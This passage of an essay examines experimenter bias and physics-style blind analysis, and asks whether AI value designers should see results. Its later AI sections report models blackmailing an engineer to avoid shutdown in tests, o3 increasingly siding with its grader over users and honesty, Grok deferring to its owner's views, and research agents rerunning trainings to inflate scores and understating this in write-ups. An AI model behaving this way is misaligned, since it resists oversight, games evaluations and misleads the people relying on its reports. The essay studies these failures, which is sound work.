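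The two main results are less contradictory than they look, because an average exaggeration of between 4 and 14 percent would fall inside both studies' intervals for assessors. The effect may also vary widely around the average. In the individual trials in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' study, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, though some of that spread was chance. Many assessors probably have no stake in the outcome, and a few may overcorrect in trying to be fair. Anyone deciding whether to blind a particular team needs to know what happens when people care about the answer, and they can't learn that from an average over all of medicine.

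### Influencing the subject

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He answered correctly even when his trainer had left the room, so it wasn't a simple trick. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst made sure that nobody in the room knew both of the numbers Hans had to add, and Hans could no longer answer correctly. He had been watching people for small movements that signaled when to stop tapping. Oser reports that Pfungst tried to suppress these movements in himself and failed.

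Rosenthal and Kermit Fode tested the same idea with rats in 1963. They randomly assigned five ordinary rats to each of 12 psychology students, who ran every rat through a simple maze ten times a day for five days. Half the students believed their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half believed theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The supposedly bright rats averaged 2.3 correct runs a day, compared with 1.5 for the supposedly dull ones.

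The students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently, which may have helped the rats learn. But the students kept the records, so some of the difference could have come from generous scoring. The study had only 12 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

An AI model could respond to its designers' expectations too, especially if they train it on their own ratings. It could pick up what they want from the wording of a question, whereas Hans had to see the person asking.

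### Which conditions value designers meet

The bias seems to be worst when people rely on subjective judgement, have many free choices and want a particular answer. The evidence for the role of subjectivity is weaker than one might expect. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Moustgaard and colleagues found no sign that bias was greater for more subjective outcomes. Subjectivity must still matter at the extreme, since, as Jeng remarks, no experimenter is likely to report that apples fall up.

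People who write an extrapolation procedure such as CEV would meet all three conditions. They would have no instrument for telling whether a result was good, so they would have to judge it by their own moral views. They would choose whom to include, how far to extrapolate and how much agreement to require, and ten such choices with three defensible options each would allow 59,049 different procedures. They would also probably care more about humanity's future than most physicists care about the value of the quantity they are measuring.

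Value designers also can't count on being corrected later by better measurements, as the physicists were. Other people kept measuring g after Einstein had moved on, and their results converged on 2 as they removed one error after another.

A narrower specification can be much safer. If a rule requires a chatbot to give correct doses of common medicines, pharmacists can check its answers against a reference book and the designers have little reason to prefer a wrong dose, so blinding the designers would achieve almost nothing. A rule about how to discuss abortion is riskier, because the designers are likely to have their own opinions and no reference book contains the answer.

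None of these studies shows how often designers would override a sound result, which they would need to know to weigh a preview's benefits against its risks. They can't work out how likely someone is to rewrite a procedure from a 36 percent exaggeration in medical trials.

How much a team can steer its results also depends on how close they are to the passing threshold. The compulsory day of rest had barely passed, so one reasonable change was enough to remove it. If all 1,000 respondents had rated a proposal 8, the cap would have lowered its average to 5, but the proposal would still have passed.

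## Whether AI developers steer models toward results they like

Researchers could measure unconscious steering directly by asking several teams to write values for an AI and letting only half of them see the results as they worked. If the teams that saw the results ended up with results closer to their own opinions than the other teams did, the difference would be due to steering. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. There is good evidence of deliberate steering at one company, but the evidence about other developers is much weaker.

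### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes its chatbot Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Grok's answers depend partly on its *system prompt*, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company can change these instructions without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that someone had manipulated Grok to avoid naming Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed both episodes on "unauthorized" changes to the system prompt. xAI also began publishing the prompts.

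Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and had promised for weeks to overhaul it. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company did not disown this change at first. Users soon noticed a shift to the right. In one answer, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" (Fortune, 2025). Within days it was also posting extremist material. According to The Decoder, xAI apologised, took Grok offline for a while and removed some of the instructions, saying that an outdated one had been included by mistake.

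New York Times reporters tried to measure the changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation, using the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a summary by FlowingData (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

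Musk went looking for a flaw in Grok because he disliked its answers, and the fix pushed many of them toward his own views. He would probably call the change a bug fix, since he thought Grok had absorbed the media's errors. The media do make errors, and a chatbot trained on news articles could repeat them. The polling team could defend capping its scores in much the same way.

Hiding Grok's answers from the people who wrote its instructions would not have stopped Musk from steering it toward answers he liked. Grok answers questions in public on X, so he could read the results at any time, and he could have overruled any custodian who worked for him. He also didn't need to see results to know which answers he wanted. With an instruction to assume that the media are biased, the preference is in the specification from the start.

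Blinding might have made the steering less accurate, since xAI moved about a third of the answers to the left even though it could see them all. But outsiders could reconstruct what happened because they had the old prompts and could rerun them. That kind of openness does more to restrain a determined owner than blinding does, especially if someone at the company can refuse the owner's orders.

### Leanings that match the maker

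If designers often bent models toward their own opinions, models from different companies and countries should lean in different directions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for such leanings indirectly, by having 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets. Each model wrote in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. The researchers then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

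Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

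Musk's politics may not be the cause of that last result. Buyl and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were ideologically similar to Grok, which is hard to explain if each model reflects its owner's politics. A model's leanings also changed with the language of the question, which could happen without any designer intending it. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models.

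A model's political leaning may come from its training text rather than from steering by its developers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, the stances in the data correlated closely with the stances the models took (r = 0.88). Most of the models already showed this pattern before their developers trained them as assistants. A chatbot can therefore lean left even if its designers don't, although a correlation across eight issues can't prove that the data caused the stances.

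To test whether state media changes a model's answers, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, further trained Llama 2, an open American model, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time. Text matching such state-coordinated news is common in the data that developers collect from the web, so a company could give its model a government's opinions by accident. This text made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in one widely available collection, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

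Other evidence points back to the developers. They usually build a model in two stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict large amounts of text, and in *post-training*, the company teaches it how to respond to people. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' names, so a model with no favourites should have had no overall preference.

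The table shows how much the four Chinese models favoured China when asked in English. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and a negative number means odds against China.

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.37 |
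| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04, so six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from where their developers are based. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight, so the count alone isn't strong evidence. In a test that includes the size of the changes, the probability of a chance result is about 3 percent. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

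These findings are compatible with the ones about training data, because Ceron and colleagues studied domestic policy, while Bladon and Bent studied disputes between countries. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that models may have preferences before post-training that their multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

Even if the leanings come from post-training, developers may not have steered the models toward them. The people who write and rate example answers may share their country's outlook, which would make this a case of built-in values. Chinese developers must also follow their government's rules for AI models. To detect steering, an investigator would need to see the versions a company rejected as well as the one it released, and know how each answered before the company chose. None of these studies had such records.

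### Companies that test their own neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political neutrality in late 2025. OpenAI's test, from October, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An OpenAI model graded the answers for faults such as expressing personal political opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier ones.

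Anthropic's November test used 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair made similar requests from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had put equal effort into both answers.

In each case the company wrote the questions, decided what counted as neutral and saw the scores. Both companies also train for neutrality. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude during training for behavior such as discussing politics in a balanced way. Neither company described keeping the scores from the people who do the training, and neither linked a particular change in a model to a particular score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies responded differently to results they liked and results they didn't.

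On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 percent and Grok 4 at 96 percent, so the results at least weren't suspiciously flattering to Anthropic. The company also released the test so that others could run it or object to the questions.

However, a neutrality test can have built-in values too. If a company's staff regard one political dispute as settled and another as open, they will probably demand balance only on the open one. Their model could then get a perfect score while taking their side every time on the one they consider settled. To catch this, people with different politics would have to help write the test.

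### Training toward a visible test

Designers who can see a test may also improve the score without improving what the test was meant to measure. Anthropic ran into this problem after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix the behavior.

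They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of bad behaviour on the test fell from 22 percent to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

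Training on conversations in which a human faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked better. These conversations were quite different from the test, where the AI itself faces the dilemma. They produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much training data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate audit.

Designers who previewed the results of an extrapolation procedure could make the first mistake too. Suppose they see that the procedure would let one group dominate everyone else, and they train it on many similar cases until the preview looks fine. This may remove the fault, or only the version of it that the preview can show. A person with a veto would then approve the result partly because the designers had trained the procedure to pass.

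Even if designers keep the test cases out of the training data, they can still fit their work to chance patterns in the scores by repeatedly choosing whichever version scores best, like the analyst who reuses her holdout. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data while watching the scores, so their success with the advice conversations would not be convincing without the separate audit.

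Researchers have also begun comparing value specifications by the behaviour they produce. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their specifications and studied which specifications led to better behaviour in new situations. Choosing a specification this way is sensible when "better" means that the model blackmails people less often, but it is more worrying when "better" means that the model reaches wiser moral conclusions.

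### Models that side with their grader

A model can also shift a result toward its designers' views without anyone asking it to. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said because xAI had made it. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok 4 had inferred on its own that it should agree with them. xAI then added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis.

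Training may encourage this kind of deference. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often another AI model, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The designers hope the model will learn to do what they intended the grader to reward. It could instead learn to work out what the grader scores highly and do that, which is known as *reward-seeking*. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended.

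Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell whether a model follows graders' preferences or users'. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the first style minus how often the second copy does. If the rates were 80 percent and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap.

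The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. Later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones, even against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed small throughout training.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

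Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained one open model to exploit its grader, which raised the model's grader gap on one coding style from 33 points to 86. The main weakness of the o3 finding is that it comes from a single run without safety training, so released models may tailor their behaviour to their graders less.

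This tendency would be especially damaging in an AI that extrapolates what people would want. Nobody knows the right answers, so the designers would have to rate the AI's practice answers by how convincing they seem. A secular team might rate the AI higher for predicting that religious belief would fade with more education, and a devout team might rate it higher for predicting the opposite. A reward-seeking AI could learn the team's opinions from these ratings and later present them as humanity's. Because the designers wouldn't have told it what to conclude, they would probably take its agreement as evidence that they were right.

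Hiding the final result from the designers wouldn't stop the AI from favoring results they like, because it would have learned their hopes during training. But a version of Højmark and colleagues' method might detect this bias. Researchers could train one copy of the AI on documents in which its designers want a compulsory weekly day of rest, and another on documents in which they oppose it. Both copies would then extrapolate the wishes of the same people. If they disagreed about the day of rest, the result would depend on the designers' hopes, which the procedure is supposed to ignore. An AI could pass this test and still be wrong about what people want, and the test would cover only the opinions researchers thought to include.

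### Assistants that can see the score

AI systems already do some of the designers' work. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train other models to score better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. An AI doing this work may be strongly biased toward choices that raise its score, even though it has no religion or political career to protect.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how two AI models behaved when they had little success in raising a score. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on AI chips and asked each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjustment for the extra time it took. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

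Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were.

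Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. For a team relying on the results, the effect is much the same as when the physicist stops looking for bugs once her answer looks right. Nobody at Epoch AI wanted a useless method to look good, and they found out only by checking the work by hand that it wasn't any better.

Blinding would have prevented the assistant from picking its luckiest run, because it couldn't have seen which run that was. It could develop its method on practice data and hand over a single version, which somebody else could run a fixed number of times on a hidden test. Blinding wouldn't have made the write-ups any more honest about where the ideas came from, so people would still have to read the assistant's working to find that out.

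An assistant that helps write an AI's values might also steer them toward results the designers like. To do this on purpose, it would need some idea of what the designers want and what the current draft produces. It could learn what they want from almost anything they write to it, including a complaint about shops closing for a day. Keeping the results from it would be much easier than hiding what the designers want, as long as the custodian doesn't use the same assistant to examine those results.

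## Whether errors can be found without seeing the answer: blind analysis in physics

In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Earlier experiments had produced widely different values. His answer would be proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to set that angle arbitrarily, at about 340 degrees, and not to tell him the exact figure. As Oser recounts, Dunnington finished his analysis using 340 degrees, and only then measured the real angle and put it into the formula.

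If the real angle was 341 degrees, Dunnington's working answer was off by about 0.3 percent, so he couldn't adjust his result to match anyone else's value precisely. He warned that an experimenter can "seek for those corrections and refinements which shift the results in the desired direction".

People who want value designers to see their results argue that an absurd answer is the best sign of a bug. Dunnington could only partly rely on that sign, but he kept all the others, because he could still inspect the rest of the apparatus and test whether it worked as it should.

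About fifty years later, the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a similar remedy to William Fairbank's team, which seemed to have found free quarks carrying a third of an electron's charge. The team levitated small niobium spheres in a magnetic field and measured their charge. Alvarez proposed adding an unknown random number to each measured charge until the analysis was complete. A sphere with a charge of 0.33 might then appear to have a charge of 0.71, and nobody deciding whether to trust that measurement could tell whether it supported the discovery.

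When the team added random numbers to new data and subtracted them at the end, values close to a third no longer appeared. Hiding the true values had kept the team from favouring measurements close to a third, but it couldn't show what had produced such measurements in the earlier data.

### How physicists hide an answer

Physicists looking for a very rare event can hide the part of the data where it would appear. One experiment searched for kaons, which are short-lived particles, that decayed into a muon and an electron. Standard theory predicted no such decays, and the experiment was sensitive enough to detect one in 100 billion. The team knew roughly what mass and sideways momentum the event would have, so it drew a box around those values and looked only at events outside it. After settling its selection rules and estimating how many ordinary events would fall inside the box, the team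 opened it and counted the events there.

Without this hidden signal box, a physicist who saw an unwelcome event could tighten a rule just enough to exclude it, or study that one event until she found something odd about it. Roodman notes that teams usually make the box larger than the region they care about, so they can choose that region's final boundaries blind too.

A box doesn't help when the answer is a single number that comes out of all the data. The KTeV experiment measured ε′/ε, which describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of kaons. Its fitting program showed the team a disguised value:

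hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

The program chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. Suppose the sign is −1, C is 0.0370, and the analysis gives 0.0021. The team sees 0.0370 − 0.0021 = 0.0349. It then corrects a flaw in its model of the detector, which raises the true result to 0.0024 and lowers the displayed value to 0.0346. The team can see how much the correction changed the result, but not whether it moved the result toward the value it hoped for. The disguised value has the same uncertainty as the true one, so the team can also calculate the uncertainty blind.

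The sign stays secret only if nobody makes a change whose effect on the true value they can predict. For example, a physicist could learn the sign by adding fake events that were sure to raise the true value. The method protects honest physicists from their own bias, which was all KTeV needed. The team unblinded the result one week before announcing it.

A graph can reveal the answer even if nobody prints the number. The BABAR experiment compared how B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time. If the two behave differently, their curves visibly lean in opposite directions. BABAR's physicists flipped one curve so that both leaned the same way, then shifted both sideways by a secret amount to hide where zero was. Drawing the fitted curve over the data would also have revealed the asymmetry, so they had to plot only the gaps between the data and the curve, which were enough to show whether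 the fit was bad.

Another method is to contaminate the data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun had knocked loose. Muons knock neutrons loose too, so the team normally threw out everything its detector recorded shortly after a muon passed. For the blind analysis, the team left in some of those events and removed some of the real ones, in fractions unknown to its members. If there were 3,000 solar events, a program might leave in 500 false ones and then hide a fifth of the total. The team would see 2,800 events and couldn't tell whether the true number was higher or lower.

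Small oversights can defeat the blinding. If the program hides a fifth of all events, including a calibration signal that the detector records every five seconds, anyone who counts those signals will learn the hidden fraction. Fake events also have to look exactly like real ones.

Astronomers on the Kilo-Degree Survey, which maps matter by measuring how its gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies, worked with three versions of their catalogue, one real and two altered. The alterations could move the main result by up to two standard deviations, and the real version was equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest answer. The team ran its whole analysis on all three versions and wrote most of its paper with all three sets of results in it.

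The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which announced its final result in June 2025, measured how fast muons wobble in a magnetic field. To hide the result from the team, people outside it set the experiment's clock slightly away from its nominal frequency and kept the exact setting secret. A clock error of 10 parts per million would shift the answer by about 80 times the final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million. The physicists could still check whether their detectors agreed with one another, because all the detectors used the same clock.

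Each of these schemes needs someone to keep the secret. Oser suggests having a person unconnected with the experiment seal the secret in an envelope. An outsider could do the same digitally by encrypting a record of what she changed, giving the team the encrypted file and keeping the key. The team couldn't read the file, but its copy would make it hard for the outsider to alter the record later.

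Physicists can also split their data, develop the analysis on a small part and then apply it unchanged to the rest. One group thought it had discovered a new particle in collisions between heavy ions, but the evidence for it disappeared when the group used this method on new data.

All these methods depend on knowing what form the answer will take. KTeV could add 0.0370 to a number and leave everything else about the experiment intact. Nobody could do the same to a description of how people will live. A custodian could replace the names of proposals with numbers, but a preview of a whole future would be much harder to disguise without also hiding what a reviewer needs to check.

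### A mistake that survived two teams

The KATRIN experiment in Karlsruhe, Germany, tries to measure the neutrino's mass. It measures the energies of electrons from decaying tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because the neutrino's mass slightly changes the number of electrons near the maximum energy. *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2024) describes an unusual way of hiding the result, which was to alter the model instead of the data. The physicists changed one part of the model, the spread of energies left in the molecule after the decay, by an unknown amount, and this shifted the neutrino's apparent mass by an unknown amount too. Two teams worked independently, first on simulated data and then on the real data with the altered model. They switched to the correct model only after they had settled the analysis procedure.

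KATRIN's physicists also used the same data to look for a *sterile neutrino*, a hypothetical fourth kind that would put a kink in the electrons' energy spectrum. They analysed the five measurement campaigns one at a time before combining them. *Sterile-neutrino search based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (Acharya, Aker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth campaign unexpectedly showed a signal of a sterile neutrino at 99.98 percent confidence. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 5,000 campaigns, or once in 1,000 sets of five. The other four campaigns, which contained most of the data, showed no such signal.

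The team stopped the unblinding to investigate. Partway through the fourth campaign, it had changed how long it measured at each voltage, and the energy scale had also drifted. The team had then combined the data from before and after without accounting for either change.

A simplified case shows how this can create a kink. Suppose the team spends 80 hours at one voltage and 20 at another, then swaps the hours in the second period. In the combined data, measurements at the first voltage mostly reflect the old energy scale, and those at the second mostly reflect the new one. A curve through both points can bend in a way that neither period's data would on their own.

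The physicists found the mistake after they had unblinded the neutrino's mass, so they had to redo the mass analysis too. Two independent teams had missed the error because comparing their results could reveal a mistake in one team's software, but not in data that both teams used.

This case gives some support to each side of the argument about looking at results. The physicists found the error because they saw part of the sterile-neutrino result, and a team that had gone straight to the combined answer might have missed it. But they didn't need to know whether sterile neutrinos exist to see that something was wrong, because five campaigns had measured the same thing and one disagreed with the rest.

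The researchers might well have missed an error that made the fourth campaign's results agree with the others. Researchers don't suspend an analysis because its results agree too well, unless they decided in advance to check for that.

While correcting the mistake, the team reviewed all its inputs again. It adopted a more complicated description of how background noise built up over time, re-evaluated the uncertainty in how electrons lose energy, and included a previously neglected angle in one of its calibration devices. These changes moved the best estimate of the mass only slightly relative to its uncertainty, but increased the systematic uncertainty. The two teams' final answers differed by no more than 4 percent of the total uncertainty. They found that the neutrino weighs less than 0.45 electronvolts, which is less than a millionth of the electron's mass.

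The physicists made these later improvements after seeing an unblinded answer, so they could have been steering the result. They report that they unblinded twice and describe what they changed in between, which makes this easier to judge.

### A test that failed at the last stage

The Dark Energy Survey measured how clumpy the universe is, using the distorted shapes of 140 million distant galaxies and the positions of 9 million nearer ones. Its physicists had good reason to worry about bias. Earlier surveys had tended to find slightly less clumpiness than measurements of the early universe predict, and a firm disagreement would mean that the standard theory of cosmology was wrong. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, explain how the team hid the answer in three layers:

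1. It rescaled the measured shapes of the galaxies by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. It altered the statistics calculated from those shapes and positions so that they resembled measurements of a different universe. The statistics still fitted together, so the team could test them against one another.
3. It ran the final calculation with the clumpiness and other properties of the universe hidden, and looked only at how well the model fitted the data.

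The team removed each layer only after the data had passed a set of tests. In the last layer, most of the tests produced a score that was roughly the share of hypothetical data sets from the model that would look less likely than the real one. A score below 0.01 counted as a failure. The team applied this threshold to 11 scores, so the chance of at least one failure was up to 11 percent even if nothing was wrong.

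It failed several, some badly. The team had sorted the nearer galaxies into six groups by distance, and the trouble seemed to come from the second group. The table shows some of the scores with and without that group.

| What the team tested | All the data | Without the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model fit everything together? | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| Does it fit if dark energy can behave differently? | 0.007 | 0.060 |
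| Do the distortions around nearer galaxies match the other measurements? | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| Do the distant galaxies' shapes match the other measurements? | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| Does the model fit the distant galaxies' shapes alone? | 0.162 | 0.153 |

The physicists reviewed most of their software and did three rounds of blind calculations. When they allowed for much larger errors in the galaxies' distances, the overall score rose only to 0.01, and the distances for the second group moved more than five standard deviations from those in the original fit. Describing the distance errors differently gave a score of 0.007. They never found the cause. After they dropped the second group, the remaining data passed, and they revealed the answer.

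Abbott and colleagues say that a detailed plan, written beforehand, set out how they would make such decisions and kept them from improvising later. The plan didn't call for dropping this particular group, which they chose because of what their investigation found. A team that removes data until its tests pass will make its data look more consistent than they really are. But these physicists couldn't see how clumpy a universe their data implied, so they couldn't choose what to remove in order to make it clumpier.

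They also had some discretion about the tests. They had exempted one comparison in advance because simulations showed that it gave low scores even when nothing was wrong. In a second version of the analysis, which used a more complicated model of where galaxies form, one score was still only 0.004 after they dropped the group. They described this as a small margin and went ahead. Even when the answer is hidden, tired people can be lenient with a test they must pass to finish.

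After unblinding, the team put the second group back to see how much the results changed. The main measure of clumpiness moved by 0.12 standard deviations and two related quantities by about 0.4. The unexplained error had hardly affected the answer, but the physicists couldn't have known that while they were deciding what to do about it.

They also found a software bug after submitting the paper. Some factors in the calculation had started from different values on different computer processes. The bug changed the averages by less than 0.02 standard deviations, so they left the published figures as they were. Blind testing had not found the bug, but its effect was so small that seeing the answer wouldn't have revealed it either.

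### What blinding costs

While the Kilo-Degree Survey team was still blind, its data failed a test for *B-modes*, a swirling pattern in the shapes of galaxies that gravity should hardly produce. The team couldn't make full use of the obvious next check, comparing each galaxy's shape with the one in the survey's earlier catalogue, because that could have revealed which of the three new catalogues was real. It warned future surveys that this method of blinding had hampered the search for subtle errors.

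The astronomers found the likely cause anyway, after checking the camera, the measurement software and the statistics. Some exposures of the same patch of sky were slightly misaligned. They removed the worst areas, which contained about 4 percent of the galaxies, and the data then passed the test. To check that it hadn't passed just because there was less data, they also tried removing similar amounts of sky at random, and the swirling pattern remained.

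So the disguise probably delayed this team a lot, but it didn't stop the team from finding the error. A better design might have avoided some of the delay. Oser argues that the best blind analyses hide only the final answer and let people look at everything else, but the Kilo-Degree Survey had hidden the answer by altering the shapes it most needed to inspect.

Oser says he has seen more acrimony about blind analysis than about almost any other topic in physics. Some physicists complain that it slows them down. He agrees that it can, and thinks this is partly the point, because people take more care the first time when they can't patch their mistakes later. He recommends listing every check you would make if your answer turned out to be absurd, and making them all before you look. If the polling team had listed beforehand what it would check after a result it hated, the list would probably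 have included both the scoring rule and the rural sample.

Another objection is "how will I know if I got the right answer?" Oser says the debate often ends as soon as someone says this aloud, because a physicist who judges her measurement by its answer isn't really measuring anything. The objection is stronger when value designers make it. If a designer learns that her principle would have a sheriff hang an innocent man, that is evidence about the principle, whereas a surprising neutrino mass is not evidence that the instrument is faulty.

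Others say they will publish their data and let other people check it. Oser answers that everyone who checks may share the same expectations. He says using several independent teams has a similar problem, because the second team may stop looking for errors once it agrees with the first.

Open-ended searches are harder to blind. A physicist looking for a particle of unknown mass doesn't know which part of the data to hide, because the particle could appear anywhere. Roodman acknowledges this, but thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, since physicists have a history of finding impressive bumps in their data that later vanished. If the team can estimate the ordinary background without looking at the region where bumps might appear, it can still fix its selection rules before looking there. Otherwise, it may have to choose between searching without blinding and not searching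 at all.

Even some routine measurements are hard to blind. To measure what fraction of particles decay in a certain way, physicists usually have to study the events they are counting. Roodman suggests adding an unknown number of simulated events and removing them at the end.

A designer who previews an AI's values is partly searching for problems they didn't anticipate. A custodian can answer questions the team wrote in advance, but nobody can write a question about a disaster they haven't imagined. To find one, somebody has to look at the whole result without a fixed idea of what would be wrong with it, which is also how people find reasons to reject things they merely dislike.

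Blinding is also weaker when a team reuses methods from an earlier analysis whose results everyone has already seen. The Dark Energy Survey's physicists had published results from their first three years of data, and their new analysis used similar rules for how much small-scale data to discard. They had tested those rules on simulations, and there is no sign that anyone had originally chosen them for the answer they gave. But if someone had, hiding the new results wouldn't have removed that bias.

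How much an earlier, unblinded choice matters depends on what prompted it. If a physicist picks a cut-off because of a chance cluster of events, the cluster won't be there in new data, and the cut-off will do little harm. But if she picks it because it removes a real kind of event that she finds inconvenient, it will keep removing those events from new data. AI companies that began blinding their designers now would be in the second position, because they would start from documents they had already revised in response to how their models behaved.

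### Changing the analysis afterwards

Physicists who work blind follow a largely unwritten rule that once you reveal the answer, you publish it. Obvious mistakes are an exception, because nobody expects a team to publish something it knows to be wrong. A team may open its box and find far more events than it expected, then realise that it forgot a source of background. Or it may remove a hidden offset and get a physically impossible number because it left out a correction.

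Oser sets conditions for using the exception. The team should report the blind answer, explain why it believes that answer is mistaken, and give a corrected answer that is plainly labeled as not blind. Before unblinding, it should also have written down which checks it would make afterward and how it might respond to the results.

The Kilo-Degree Survey's astronomers mostly left their analysis unchanged after unblinding. They found that their disagreement with measurements of the early universe had shrunk by about two standard deviations since their previous results, so they reanalysed the old data with the new methods to find out why. Most of the difference came from better estimates of the galaxies' distances and from chance variation in newly observed parts of the sky. They reported this without changing their method.

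The exception needs a test of what counts as an obvious mistake, or it will apply so often that the rule has little effect. A reasonable test is whether people would call something a mistake without knowing which way it moved the answer. Nobody would defend combining KATRIN's data from two periods with different energy scales, or using the polling team's rural sample, which undercounted the devout, so both count as obvious mistakes.

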